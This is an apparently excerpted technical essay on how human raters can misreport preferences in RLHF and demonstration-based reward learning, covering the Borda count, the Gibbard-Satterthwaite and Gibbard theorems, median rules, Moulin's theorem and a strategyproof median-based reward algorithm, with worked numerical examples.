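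Public leaderboards come closer to a plain Borda count, since they publish the ranking itself. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to visitors' votes, effectively uses Borda scores. Someone who wants one model at the top, and can tell which model wrote which reply, could therefore vote against that model's closest rival whenever the rival meets a weak opponent.

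To bury the right option, a rater has to know which one most threatens their favourite. They also have to know that the options they move up are too weak to win. A supporter of b who mistook d for the main rival would gain nothing by trying to bury it, since they already rank d last.

### Demonstrations that match features

People can also mislead a system that learns by watching them. Fickinger and colleagues studied a method in which each person performs a task once, and the system fits reward weights that make all the demonstrations together as likely as possible. At the best fit, the system's own behaviour has the same expected feature totals as the average demonstration. So a person who wants particular totals can work backwards. With N demonstrators, the ideal false demonstration has features

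N × (the totals they want) − (the sum of everyone else's totals)

Suppose two people teach a delivery robot by each walking for ten minutes, and the feature is how many of those minutes they spend on quiet streets. The first person spends 4, and the second wants the robot to spend 6. If the second person honestly spends 6, the robot averages 5. If they spend 2 × 6 − 4 = 8 instead, the robot averages the 6 they want.

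In a larger problem, the ideal false demonstration may be impossible. It might require 12 minutes on quiet streets during a ten-minute walk, or a jump between distant parts of a map. Fickinger and colleagues therefore look for the possible demonstration whose feature totals come closest to the ideal. They solve for how often the person is in each place and takes each action at each step, within the limits set by the rules of movement. This is a least-squares problem, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

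In a small simulated grid, the solver found the best false demonstration very quickly, which matters because some researchers had hoped that good lies would be too hard to compute. This demonstration differed from what the person would have done alone, and it depended on what the other person had demonstrated. Total welfare was clearly lower when the person lied than when they were honest.

However, the least-squares search can understate regret because it weights misses on all features equally, even though the person may care a lot about one feature and little about another. This makes no difference when the ideal totals are achievable, because the robot then ends up with the same feature totals as if the liar had been its only teacher. When they aren't achievable, a different demonstration may benefit the liar more than the one the search finds.

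To calculate the best lie, a person has to know the learning method, the number of demonstrators and the sum of the others' feature totals, though a rough guess at the sum is often good enough. In the walking example, the second person wants the robot to walk 6 minutes on quiet streets, and honesty gets them 5. If they guess that the other person will walk 3 minutes there when the true figure is 4, they will walk 9 and the robot will average 6.5, which is still closer to what they want. Any guess between 2 and 6 helps them, but a guess of 7 would make them lie in the wrong direction and get a worse result than honesty.

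### When the respondent knows less

In the test as described, the simulated liar knows everyone else's reports, which real raters rarely do. A developer can make the test more realistic by drawing many possible sets of reports from past data, showing the liar only what a real rater could find out, and averaging the liar's gain over all the draws.

Holliday and colleagues did this for voting by training more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically under eight voting rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received its voter's preferences and one limited kind of information about the election, such as how many first-place votes each candidate had.

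Borda was highly manipulable even by networks that knew only which candidate in each pair a majority preferred. That fits the example above, where a voter can tell from the majorities that a is b's only serious rival. First-place counts were much less useful, and with six candidates they were barely enough to manipulate Borda. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, resisted networks with limited information fairly well, although a voter who knew every ballot could exploit it. Limiting what voters know therefore protects some rules far better than others, and Borda, the rule that pooled reward learning resembles, is among those it protects least.

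Holliday and colleagues point out that a single voter almost never changes the result of an election with thousands of voters. Individual raters may still have some influence in RLHF, because only a few people may have rated a given kind of prompt, and because every answer slightly shifts the fitted scores even when the top reply stays the same.

In a large pool, organised groups are a bigger worry than individuals. If the Borda example is multiplied by a thousand, 3,000 raters prefer a, 2,000 prefer b, and reply a leads by 1,000 points. One person who buries a cuts that lead by only two points, but if 501 people do it, just over a quarter of b's supporters, b wins. A developer should therefore run the test on groups as well as individuals, and record how many people have to lie together to benefit.

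## What no mechanism can do

Welfare maximisation, MaxMin-RLHF and the Borda count all reward some respondents for lying, so a developer might hope to find a better method. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that, under fairly general conditions, only one kind of method is immune, and few developers would want it. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem concerns mechanisms that take everyone's ranking of some outcomes and choose one of them:

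*If at least three outcomes are possible, and each respondent may hold any ranking of them, then every strategyproof mechanism is a dictatorship.*

A dictatorship always gives one fixed respondent, the dictator, their favourite possible outcome. It is strategyproof because the dictator gets whatever they ask for and nobody else's report affects the outcome.

### What the conditions mean

The theorem requires at least three outcomes that the mechanism could choose. With only two, a majority vote is strategyproof, since voting for the reply you like less can only help it win. Conitzer and Walsh's *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* states the theorem with a separate exception for rules under which some option never wins. That exception matters only when fewer than three options can win. If a developer bans one of five replies, the theorem still applies to the remaining four.

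"Any ranking" means that the developer can't rule out any order of preference in advance. Suppose an assistant can respond to questions about drug doses by answering, answering with a warning, or refusing. There are six ways to rank these, and the mechanism has to work for all six, including the rankings of people who like the warning least. If the developer could be sure that nobody ranks the warning last, the theorem wouldn't apply.

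The theorem also assumes that the mechanism works without randomness, so the same reports always lead to the same outcome. It further assumes that the mechanism can't pay or charge respondents, and that they care only about the outcome, which they all share.

Strategyproofness is a demanding standard because honesty must be each person's best strategy whatever the others report. Ten people can rank three outcomes in about 60 million combinations, and a mechanism fails if anyone can gain by lying in even one of them.

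### The menu principle

The easiest proof uses the menus introduced earlier to test for regret. A respondent's menu is the set of outcomes they could bring about, given everyone else's reports. A mechanism is strategyproof exactly when honesty always gets each respondent their favourite outcome on their menu. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, credit this principle to Peter Hammond's 1979 work.

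Every outcome on the menu results from some report, so if a respondent's honest report didn't lead to their favourite, they could do better by lying. Conversely, if honesty always leads to their favourite, lying can't get them anything better, because every lie also leads to an outcome on the same menu.

*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) describes how, in a majority vote between yes and no, your menu contains both options if the other votes leave you decisive and only one if they don't. Either way, voting honestly gets you the best option on your menu. Under the Borda count, honest ranking doesn't always do this. In the earlier example with five raters, the rater who buried reply a had a menu of a and b. They preferred b, but an honest ranking would have gotten them a.

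Menus also help explain a mechanism to the people using it. Gonczarowski and colleagues note that real participants in strategyproof mechanisms often misreport anyway, possibly because they can't see that honesty is safe. They suggest describing a mechanism in two steps: other people's reports determine your menu, and then you get whatever you ranked highest on it. A rater who reads this can see at once that lying won't help them.

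### A proof for two people and three replies

Ana and Ben each rank three replies, a, b and c, and the mechanism picks one. We write abc for the ranking that puts a first and c last. We assume that the mechanism is strategyproof and that each reply wins under some pair of rankings. Ben's menu then depends only on Ana's report, and the proof consists of working out what that menu can contain.

**Ana's favourite is always on Ben's menu.** Some pair of reports makes her favourite, *a*, win. If Ben keeps his report from that pair and Ana reports honestly, *a* must still win, because otherwise she would switch to her own report from that pair. So Ben can make *a* win when Ana is honest, which puts *a* on his menu.

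**Ben's menu depends only on Ana's favourite.** Suppose c were on Ben's menu when Ana reports abc but not when she reports acb. If Ben's ranking is cab, he gets c in the first case and a in the second. Ana would then report acb when her true ranking is abc, because that gets her a, her favourite. If c were on the menu only when she reports acb, she would gain by reporting abc when her true ranking is acb. The same argument applies to b if Ben's ranking is bac.

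**The menu can't contain exactly two replies.** Suppose Ana's favourite is a and Ben's menu contains only a and b. As just shown, the menu is the same if her ranking is acb. Let Ben's ranking be cba. He can't have c, so he gets b, which Ana likes least. If Ana had claimed that c was her favourite, c would have been on the menu and Ben would have taken it. Ana prefers c to b, so she would lie.

**The menu is the same size whatever Ana's favourite is.** Suppose Ben could get only a when Ana's favourite is a, but any of the three when her favourite is b. Now suppose Ana ranks the options b, a, c and Ben's favourite is c. If she is honest, Ben takes c, her last choice. If she claims a is her favourite, she gets a, which she prefers to c.

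That leaves two possibilities. If Ben's menu always contains only Ana's favourite, Ana is a dictator. If it always contains all three replies, Ben gets his own favourite every time, so Ben is a dictator.

The same steps work with more than three outcomes. Larger groups need a longer argument by induction, which begins by treating two respondents who submit the same ranking as one person.

The third step works only if Ana can rank b last. If b is the drug-dose warning and nobody ranks it last, there is no contradiction, and a mechanism that gives Ben a menu of a and b can be strategyproof.

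### Why a cleverer questionnaire doesn't help

Replacing rankings with scores out of ten, written critiques or long interviews does not solve the problem of strategic answers. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved this for game forms, which are rules that turn people's actions, such as moving a slider or writing an essay, into an outcome. A dominant strategy is a way of acting that is at least as good for a person as any other, whatever everyone else does. Gibbard showed that a game form can guarantee everyone a dominant strategy only if one person can dictate the outcome or no more than two outcomes are possible.

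Scoring shows the difficulty. Suppose raters score three replies from 0 to 10 and the reply with the highest total wins. One rater's true scores are 10, 6 and 0. The table gives two possible sets of totals from the other raters.

| Reply | This rater's true score | Others' total, first case | Others' total, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| b | 6 | 25 | 20 |
| c | 0 | 10 | 28 |

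In the first case, b beats a by 31 to 30 if the rater scores honestly, but the rater could make a win by scoring b below 5. In the second, c beats b by 28 to 26 if the rater scores honestly, but the rater could make b win by scoring it above 8. No single score for b is best in both cases, so the rater has to guess how the others will score.

Gibbard's theorem covers every other format because the developer could turn any questionnaire back into a ranking. If a questionnaire gave everyone a dominant way of answering, the developer could ask only for each person's ranking and have software fill in the questionnaire with the best answers for someone with that ranking. Nobody would gain by submitting a false ranking, because the software would only replace their best answers with ones that are no better. This would be a strategyproof mechanism based on rankings, which must be a dictatorship if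 at least three outcomes are possible.

Every reply that could win before this conversion can still win after it. Suppose some set of answers produces reply c. We can replace each person's answers, one person at a time, with the dominant answers of someone whose favourite is c. The winner is still c after each replacement, because the old answers produced c and dominant answers can't do worse for someone whose favourite is c. So if everyone ranks c first, the software also produces c.

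Asking follow-up questions doesn't avoid the problem, because a person's action is then their whole plan for answering any question that might come up. Having the mechanism produce a shortlist instead of a winner doesn't help either. Conitzer and Walsh point out that someone eventually has to pick one option from the shortlist, and the shortlist and the pick together form a rule that the theorem covers.

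### The revelation principle

Having software answer on people's behalf is an example of the revelation principle. In general, if people settle into a pattern of strategic behaviour under one mechanism, a developer can build another that asks for their preferences directly, strategises for them and produces the same outcome. They then have no reason to misreport.

The three people who shared an assistant's caution setting had ideals of 2, 4 and 9. When the system took the mean of their reports, they exaggerated until the outcome settled at 4. The developer could instead ask for their ideals, calculate where the exaggerating would end up, and adopt that setting, which is again 4. The third person couldn't raise the setting by claiming 10, and the first couldn't lower it by claiming 0, because the calculation already includes as much exaggeration as they could manage.

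In this example, honesty is best whatever the others report, which is more than the principle usually guarantees. Conitzer and Walsh explain that the usual version makes honesty best only on average, given what a person believes about everyone else. To get a strategyproof mechanism, the developer has to start from one in which everyone already has a dominant strategy. The caution setting is an exception because everyone's preferences lie along a single line, so some rankings never occur.

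Economists usually welcome the revelation principle because it lets them study only mechanisms that ask for preferences directly. Combined with the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, though, it means developers can't avoid the problem by asking indirectly. If no direct mechanism without a dictator can make honesty a dominant strategy, no indirect mechanism without one can give everyone a dominant strategy either.

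The principle assumes that people can work out their best action. Conitzer and Walsh cite a 2004 result by Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showing that, in some settings, a mechanism that gives people a reason to lie does at least as well as any truthful one, and strictly better if people fail to find their best lies.

### What strategyproofness costs in RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues used the theorem to calculate how much welfare a strategyproof RLHF method can lose. In their worst case, where the best policy gives the k raters an average utility of almost exactly 1, a strategyproof method falls short by at least (k − 1)/k, so it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this limit, which would hold even if the developer could estimate every reported reward function perfectly.

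The proof turns an election into a training problem. There is one prompt, and each possible reply has a feature that no other reply shares. A rater's weights are therefore the values they put on each reply, so any ranking can occur. Each rater values their favourite reply at 1, their second choice at 1 − δ for a tiny δ, and every other reply at close to zero. A strategyproof training method would give a strategyproof voting rule, so the method must either have a dictator or choose from at most two replies.

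Suppose there are ten raters and four replies, δ is 0.01, and rater 1 is the dictator. Rater 1 ranks the replies abcd and the other nine rank them bcda.

| Reply | Value to rater 1 | Value to each of the other nine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| b | 0.99 | 1 | 0.999 |
| c | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.892 |
| d | 0 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The dictator, rater 1, gets reply a, which gives an average of 0.1. Reply b would have given 0.999, so the loss is 0.899, and it approaches 9/10 as δ shrinks. Switching to b would have made little difference to rater 1, but a strategyproof mechanism can't take that into account, because any rater could exaggerate how much they mind.

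If the method instead chooses only between two replies, say a and b, and all ten raters rank c first and d second, everyone gets almost nothing when they could have had 1. This part of the proof needs at least four replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues write the condition as k ≥ 4, although k is their symbol for the number of labelers. With only three replies, whenever all the raters agree, one of the two replies the method can choose is their first or second choice, so the loss could be tiny.

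The same limit holds for policies that choose replies at random, by a theorem about lotteries in Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978).

With values like these, a dictatorship can't do worse than 1/k. The dictator's favourite is worth 1 to the dictator and at least 0 to everyone else, so the average is at least 1/k, and no reply can average more than 1. The bound is therefore exact for this kind of problem, and no strategyproof method can have a better worst case.

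### Whether real preferences are varied enough

The bound depends on raters being able to hold any ranking, which they can when every reply has its own feature. When replies share features, far fewer rankings may be possible. Suppose replies differ only in detail and warmth, and one of three replies lies exactly halfway between the other two on both. If a rater's value for a reply is a weighted sum of its features, the middle reply is always worth the average of the other two. It can never be anyone's strict favourite or strict last choice, so only two of the six strict rankings can occur.

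Weighted sums don't avoid the problem in general, though, because more features allow more rankings. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe real chatbot replies with 15 features. A ranking of 16 replies depends on the 15 gaps in value between consecutive replies, and a rater has 15 weights that can set those gaps. Unless the replies' features happen to line up in some special way, every possible ranking results from some set of weights. People's actual preferences may not vary this much. A developer could investigate this by checking which rankings appear in the data.

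Wojtowicz and colleagues find that linear preferences allow strategyproof methods that the classical theorems rule out. But in their model, each prompt has only two possible replies, so a separate vote can settle each prompt. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' setting, raters disagree about four or more replies to the same prompt.

### What the theorems leave open

If a mechanism isn't strategyproof, there is at least one situation in which someone can get a better outcome for themselves by misreporting their preferences. That situation may be rare, the person may not recognise it, and they may prefer to be honest anyway.

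Lies that benefit a rater also don't always do much damage. Suppose that in the example with ten raters, the developer picks the reply with the highest total reported value, with each value limited to between 0 and 1. People can game this method in some situations, but here rater 1 can't gain by lying. Reply a can get at most 1 point, all from rater 1, while b gets 9 from the other raters alone. Rater 1 could make c win by overstating its value and claiming that b is worthless, but they like c far less than b. This method therefore achieves the best possible average of 0.999 in the same case used to prove the bound, while the dictatorship achieves 0.1. I think this is a good reason not to put strategyproofness above everything else.

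Conitzer and Walsh make a similar point about elections where the candidate with the most first-choice votes wins. If supporters of a hopeless third candidate switch to one of the two leaders, the winner may well be the person who would have won an honest runoff. But they also warn that a third candidate whom most people like can lose because everyone expects them to, and the organiser never finds out how popular they were. They add that tactical voting gives well-informed voters more influence and wastes everyone's effort. For a developer, the missing information may be the worst of these problems, because a reward model trained on tactical votes would carry the error over to other prompts.

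The theorems also allow good mechanisms when preferences have a known structure. Some systems for matching applicants to schools or hospitals are strategyproof for the applicants, have very many possible outcomes and have no dictator. This is possible because each applicant cares only about their own place, which rules out most rankings of the full set of outcomes. The equivalent in AI would be to give every user their own version of a model. This wouldn't settle disagreements about how the model should treat other people, because users would care about each other's versions too.

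Developers can't make people's preferences fit an expected pattern by rejecting every ballot that doesn't fit it. Conitzer and Walsh observe that this just forces people with unusual preferences to misreport them.

### How Arrow's theorem differs

It's easy to confuse these results with Arrow's impossibility theorem, which also ends with a dictator. Kenneth Arrow asked how to combine individual rankings into a group ranking, and his theorem would hold even if everyone were perfectly honest. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies it to RLHF. With three or more alternatives, a rule must be dictatorial if it meets three conditions:

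- If everyone prefers a to b, the group ranking puts a above b.
- How the group ranks a against b depends only on how individuals rank a against b.
- The group ranking is consistent, so if a is at least as good as b and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c.

Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can align AI systems through RLHF while treating every rater equally. That conclusion depends on the second condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which a developer could reasonably give up. It would hold even if raters never lied, because Arrow's theorem, unlike the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, still matters when the developer knows raters' true preferences.

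The difference affects which remedies work. The Borda count satisfies Arrow's other conditions and has no dictator, so a developer who gives up independence can use it, but raters can still game it by exploiting its violation of independence. The rater who buried a changed only how they ranked a against c and d, not against b. Scores out of ten also fall outside Arrow's theorem, which concerns rankings, but Gibbard's 1973 theorem covers them.

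### Ways round the theorem

Since the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem needs all its conditions at once, a developer can look for a way out by dropping any one of them.

| Condition | What a developer can do without it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| At least three possible outcomes | Hold a majority vote between two replies, or split a decision into separate two-way votes | Whoever chooses the two options has a lot of power |
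| Any ranking allowed | Take a median when preferences are single-peaked | People's preferences have to fit the pattern |
| No chance | Draw a respondent, or a pair of replies, at random | Each draw ignores most respondents or most replies |
| No payments | Charge people for the effect of their reports on others | Respondents have to be able and willing to pay |
| Honesty best in every situation | Accept small gains from lying, or make profitable lies hard to find | Some people may still lie |
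| Respondents care about the outcome | Hire raters with no stake in it and pay them for informative answers | Raters may not want what the system's users want |
| Everyone shares one outcome | Give each person their own model | People still disagree about how models should treat others |

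## Combining reports with a median

The three people with ideal caution settings of 2, 4 and 9 had reason to exaggerate because the system adopted the mean of their reports. If it adopts the median, the middle report, honest answers produce a setting of 4, and nobody can move the setting closer to their own ideal by misreporting.

Each person's menu shows why. With the other two reports fixed, one person can only move the median within the range between them.

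| Ideal | Other two reports | Settings this person can bring about | Closest to their ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 and 9 | 4 to 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 and 9 | 2 to 9 | 4 |
| 9 | 2 and 4 | 2 to 4 | 4 |

The same holds for any other numbers. If your ideal lies inside the range, reporting it makes it the median. If it lies outside, reporting it gets you the nearer end of the range, which is the best you can do.

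The exaggerated reports also produced a mean of 4, but the median gives the developer a better chance of learning people's real ideals. The incentive to be honest is still weak, because the median removes the reason to lie without penalising lying. For example, the third person could report 10 instead of 9 and the median would stay the same.

All this depends on single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they lie from it on either side. People may mind overshooting more than undershooting, or the reverse. But suppose the third person thinks moderate caution combines the drawbacks of high and low caution, and so prefers a setting of 2 to a setting of 4. They would then benefit from reporting 0, which would make the median 2.

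With an even number of people, the median is usually taken as the average of the two middle reports, which again gives people a reason to misreport. If a fourth person has an ideal of 6, honest reports give a setting of 5, but the fourth person can raise it to 5.5 by reporting 7. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, note that always taking the lower of the two middle reports, or always the upper, removes this incentive.

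The median also resists coordinated lying by groups. To raise it, someone whose ideal is at or below the current setting has to report a higher number, and that person would be worse off if the median rose. So no group can lie in a way that benefits all its members. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) credits the economist Hervé Moulin with proving the general result in 1980, that a rule for single-peaked preferences that resists lying by individuals also resists it by groups.

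### Moulin's theorem

Moulin also worked out which other rules are strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose a rule treats all n respondents alike and never picks a point outside the range of their reports. Then it is strategyproof exactly when it has the form

outcome = median(the n reports, and n − 1 fixed votes)

The developer chooses the fixed votes, often called phantoms, before seeing any reports. They count like extra reports that never change, so they give nobody a new reason to lie. With three people there are two fixed votes, which the developer can use to bias the result toward higher or lower values.

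| Fixed votes | Outcome for ideals 2, 4 and 9 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 4 | The fixed votes cancel out, leaving the ordinary median |
| 0 and 0 | 2 | The lowest report always wins |
| 10 and 10 | 9 | The highest report always wins |
| 5 and 10 | 5 | The rule leans towards caution |
| 3.33 and 6.67 | 4 | The rule imitates a mean |

By choosing the fixed votes, the developer decides how to settle extreme disagreements. The outcome is the lower fixed vote if one person reports 10 and the other two report 0, and the higher one if two report 10 and one reports 0. If the developer picks 5 and 10, one person's demand for maximum caution is enough to get a setting of 5.

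Dropping either of the other conditions allows more rules. A rule that can return a value outside the range of the reports has n + 1 fixed votes instead of n − 1, as Caragiannis and colleagues explain. If the rule can also treat people differently, it needs a fixed value for every subset of respondents, as *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) sets out. A developer could use such a rule to give doctors more say than other respondents about medical answers.

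With the evenly spaced votes in the last row, the outcome matches the split when everyone reports one extreme or the other. If three people in ten report 10 and the rest report 0, the setting is 3. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) cites a proof by Freeman and colleagues that this is the only strategyproof rule that is proportional in this way, treats people alike and never jumps when a report changes slightly.

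A median with evenly spaced fixed votes also gives the outcome that the mean reaches after everyone exaggerates, which is either someone's ideal or the share of people who want more. So the direct mechanism suggested earlier, which calculates that outcome, is the same as this median.

### A median for reward models

Chatbot raters compare replies instead of naming a point on a line, and they care about many qualities at once. Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, adapts the median to this case. The MLEs, or maximum likelihood estimates, are weights fitted to each rater's choices with the Bradley-Terry model.

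As in the earlier examples with detail and warmth, a rater's reward for a reply is a weighted sum of its features. There are d features and k raters, and each rater compares n pairs of replies.

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons alone.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, large enough that all k sets probably contain the true weights.
3. Pick one possible weight vector from each rater's set and take the median of each feature's weights separately. Doing this for every possible choice gives a set of possible medians.
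4. Score each policy by its value under whichever possible median is worst for it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

Suppose three raters care about detail and warmth, and a policy's average on each feature can be anything from −1 to 1. The developer estimates the raters' weights for detail as 0.9, 0.3 and −0.6, and for warmth as −0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. Each estimate could be off by 0.2. (Real confidence sets are ellipsoids, which link errors on different features, but treating the features separately keeps the arithmetic simple.)

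| | Weight for detail | Weight for warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.7 to 1.1 | −0.4 to 0 |
| Rater 2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Rater 3 | −0.8 to −0.4 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Possible medians | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

Every possible median is positive, so the algorithm chooses the policy with the most detail and warmth. That policy's worst-case value is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

With fewer comparisons, the estimates might be off by as much as 0.35, so the median weight for detail could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.65. A detailed policy would do badly if the true median were negative, and a terse one would do badly if it were positive, so the algorithm sets detail to 0. That is a medium amount of detail on the developer's scale of −1 to 1, but it would mean the tersest possible replies if the scale ran from 0 to 1.

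### How much a rater can still gain

If the developer knew every rater's reported weights exactly, the algorithm would be strategyproof, given the assumption about achievable features discussed below. With estimation errors, a rater could still gain a little by lying.

Suppose one rater strongly favors warmth, another strongly opposes it, and a third has a weight of only 0.1, which is the median. With an error of 0.2, the developer can tell only that the third rater's weight is between −0.1 and 0.3, so the algorithm sets warmth to 0 and that rater gains nothing. If the rater answers as though their weight were 0.5, the range becomes 0.3 to 0.7, the algorithm sets warmth to 1, and the rater gains 0.1. A rater with a true weight of 0.5 wouldn't need to exaggerate. So exaggerating helps only raters who care too little for the developer to tell which way they lean, and their gain is small.

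Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, rater i's gain from lying is at most

constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

δ is the probability of the guarantee failing that the developer is willing to accept, and κᵢ (kappa) measures how badly rater i's comparisons cover the policies the developer could choose. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound is of order κ√(d/n), so it halves with four times as many comparisons from each rater and doubles with four times as many features.

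Let z be a policy's average features and Σ a matrix recording how much the replies in rater i's pairs differ on each feature. Then κᵢ is the largest value of √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) over all policies. Suppose the two replies in each of a rater's pairs differ by 1 on either detail or warmth and match on the other. If half the pairs test each feature, κ is √(1/0.5 + 1/0.5) = 2. If only 2 per cent test warmth, κ is √(1/0.98 + 1/0.02), or about 7.1, and the rater needs about 13 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Raters can't change κ by lying, because it depends on the pairs they see, not their answers.

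The constant can be large because it includes a factor of 2 + exp(M) + exp(−M), where M is the largest absolute reward a reply can have. That factor is about 5 when M is 1 and about 150 when M is 5, so getting the same bound takes nearly 900 times as many comparisons when M is 5. When raters strongly prefer one reply, they pick it almost every time, so their answers give little information about how strong the preference is.

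### Why the comparisons must cover every policy

Guarantees for ordinary RLHF usually need good data only about the best policy, because they compare the trained policy with that one. When raters might misreport, the developer has to keep honesty nearly optimal for each rater whatever the others report, whether they push the system towards curt replies or towards flattery. If a rater's comparisons provided little information about flattery, the developer could have a poor estimate of the rater's views, even from honest answers, in a case where those views decided the outcome.

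In the proof, how much a rater could lose by reporting honestly depends on how well their data cover the policy that the algorithm would choose if it knew their weights perfectly. That policy depends on everyone else's reports, so Kleine Buening and colleagues take the worst case over all policies. To cover that case well, a developer would have to pay people to compare replies that no sensible company would release. A dataset made up mostly of good replies from a well-behaved model would cover some policies poorly and so have a large κ.

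If the developer only wants honesty to be a rater's best choice when everyone else is honest, the comparisons need to cover just the policy that honest reports produce.

### Why more raters may need many more comparisons

A second theorem bounds the welfare lost by using this algorithm instead of choosing the best policy for the group. If everyone is honest, then with high probability the average loss per rater is at most of order

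√(d/k) + k × √(d/n) × C

again leaving out logarithms. C measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy, using the rater whose data cover it worst. The first term comes from using a median where welfare depends on the mean, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. The second comes from errors in estimating weights, and for a fixed n it grows with the number of raters.

The second term has a factor of k because the proof changes one rater's weights at a time from true to estimated and adds up how far each change could move the median. To keep that term constant when the number of raters doubles, each rater must make four times as many comparisons, so the total rises eightfold. Halving the whole bound takes four times as many raters and 64 times as many comparisons from each, or 256 times as many comparisons in total.

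The actual loss is probably much smaller than the bound. If every estimate of a weight is within 0.1 of the true value, the median of the estimates is within 0.1 of the median of the true values, whether there are three raters or 3,000. So adding up the raters' errors greatly overstates the loss, as long as each rater's comparisons test every feature well. The bound gets worse as the number of raters, k, grows even when all the raters have identical weights, although extra raters would do no obvious harm in that case.

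Raters can exaggerate to keep their weights away from zero without weakening the welfare bound. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any dominant strategy keeps the true direction of each preference, and exaggerating in that direction only makes the algorithm less likely to mistake it. The reported strengths would still be wrong, which would matter to anyone who reused the data.

Kleine Buening and colleagues presented this work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It is theoretical and includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how many comparisons the algorithm would need with real raters, or whether the worst-case search in step 4 would be practical with hundreds of features.

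### Features that fill a box

These guarantees assume that the averages a policy can achieve fill a box. With two features, the box is a rectangle, so if the system can be very detailed and it can be very warm, it can also be both at once, or either without the other. Under this assumption, the earlier result that a strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare does not apply.

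The worst case behind the 1/k limit violates this assumption. In that case, each reply to a single prompt has its own feature, so giving one reply more often means giving another less often.

When features trade off, people can still gain by misreporting their weights, even if the system takes the median of each weight. In the earlier test, reply a had (detail, warmth) features of (1/2, 1/2) and reply b had (3/4, 0). Suppose three raters have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1). The median weights are 1 for detail and 1 for warmth, so reply a wins by 1 to 3/4. If the first rater instead reports (3, 0), the median weight for detail rises to 3. Reply b then wins by 2.25 to 2, and the first rater's utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

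If the system could also produce replies at (3/4, 1/2) and (1/2, 0), along with everything in between, the features would fill a rectangle. Honest reports would then lead to (3/4, 1/2), the best outcome for all three raters, and the first rater would have nothing to gain from misreporting.

The other assumption, that rewards are weighted sums of features, conflicts with the example that opened this section. A person whose reward is a weight times the caution setting always wants either 0 or 10, so the assumption rules out an ideal of 4. If the developer drew pairs from across the scale and fitted straight lines to the answers, the people with ideals of 2 and 4 would appear to want less caution and the third person more, so the algorithm would choose 0, which nobody wanted.

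A developer could account for people whose ideal caution setting is in the middle by adding the square of the setting as a second feature. But a system can't have a high average caution and a low average squared caution, so the achievable combinations of the two features don't fill a box. Richer features make the linear model more believable but weaken the assumption that the features fill a box.

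The box arises naturally when each feature belongs to a separate prompt with two possible replies. This setup is close to the question-by-question voting that Wojtowicz and colleagues study.

### A majority vote on each feature

On a box, the developer can set each feature without affecting the others, so the best policy for a given set of weights depends only on their signs. It sets every feature with a positive weight to its maximum and every feature with a negative weight to its minimum.

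With enough data, only the sign of each median matters. If the number of raters is odd, the median weight for warmth is positive exactly when more than half of them want more warmth. The algorithm amounts to a majority vote on each feature, with a cautious compromise where the result is unclear. A developer who was confident about the box could skip the comparisons and ask raters whether they want more or less of each feature.

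The vote doesn't account for how strongly raters feel, which can leave every rater worse off. Suppose three raters care about three features, each ranging from −1 to 1.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Utility if all are at 1 | Utility if all are at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| Median weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |

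For each feature, two of the three raters want more of it, so the algorithm sets all three features to 1. All three raters would rather have every feature at −1. Rater 1 can't bring this about alone, because claiming to want less of everything would lower features 2 and 3 but leave feature 1 at its maximum, giving Rater 1 a utility of −5. But if any two raters make that claim together, all the features drop to −1 and everyone gains. The median resists misreporting by groups when there is only one feature, but not when there are several.

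Maximising total reported reward would have led to −1 for every feature here, because the threes add more to the total than smaller reports do. It would also have given a rater a reason to report a three as a ten.

### When the median and the mean disagree

In that example, the median weight for each feature is 1, but the mean is −1/3. The welfare theorem depends on the median and mean being close when there are many raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues try to prove this by treating raters' weights as independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails.

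The argument is that the median can exceed the population mean by some amount t only if at least half the raters exceed it by t. If the chance of any one rater doing so is well under a half, this becomes very unlikely as the number of raters grows. But the chance can be more than a half, as it is when the population consists of three equally large groups with the weights in the table. On every feature, two thirds of people have a weight of 1, which exceeds the mean by 4/3. Adding raters therefore makes the median more likely to be 1 and doesn't bring it closer to the mean of −1/3.

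These weights have no tails, so they meet the stated condition, but the welfare bound still fails. The average loss stays near 2 however many raters the developer hires. The result needs a further assumption, such as weights spread symmetrically around their mean. On a box, it is enough for the median and the mean to have the same sign on each feature.

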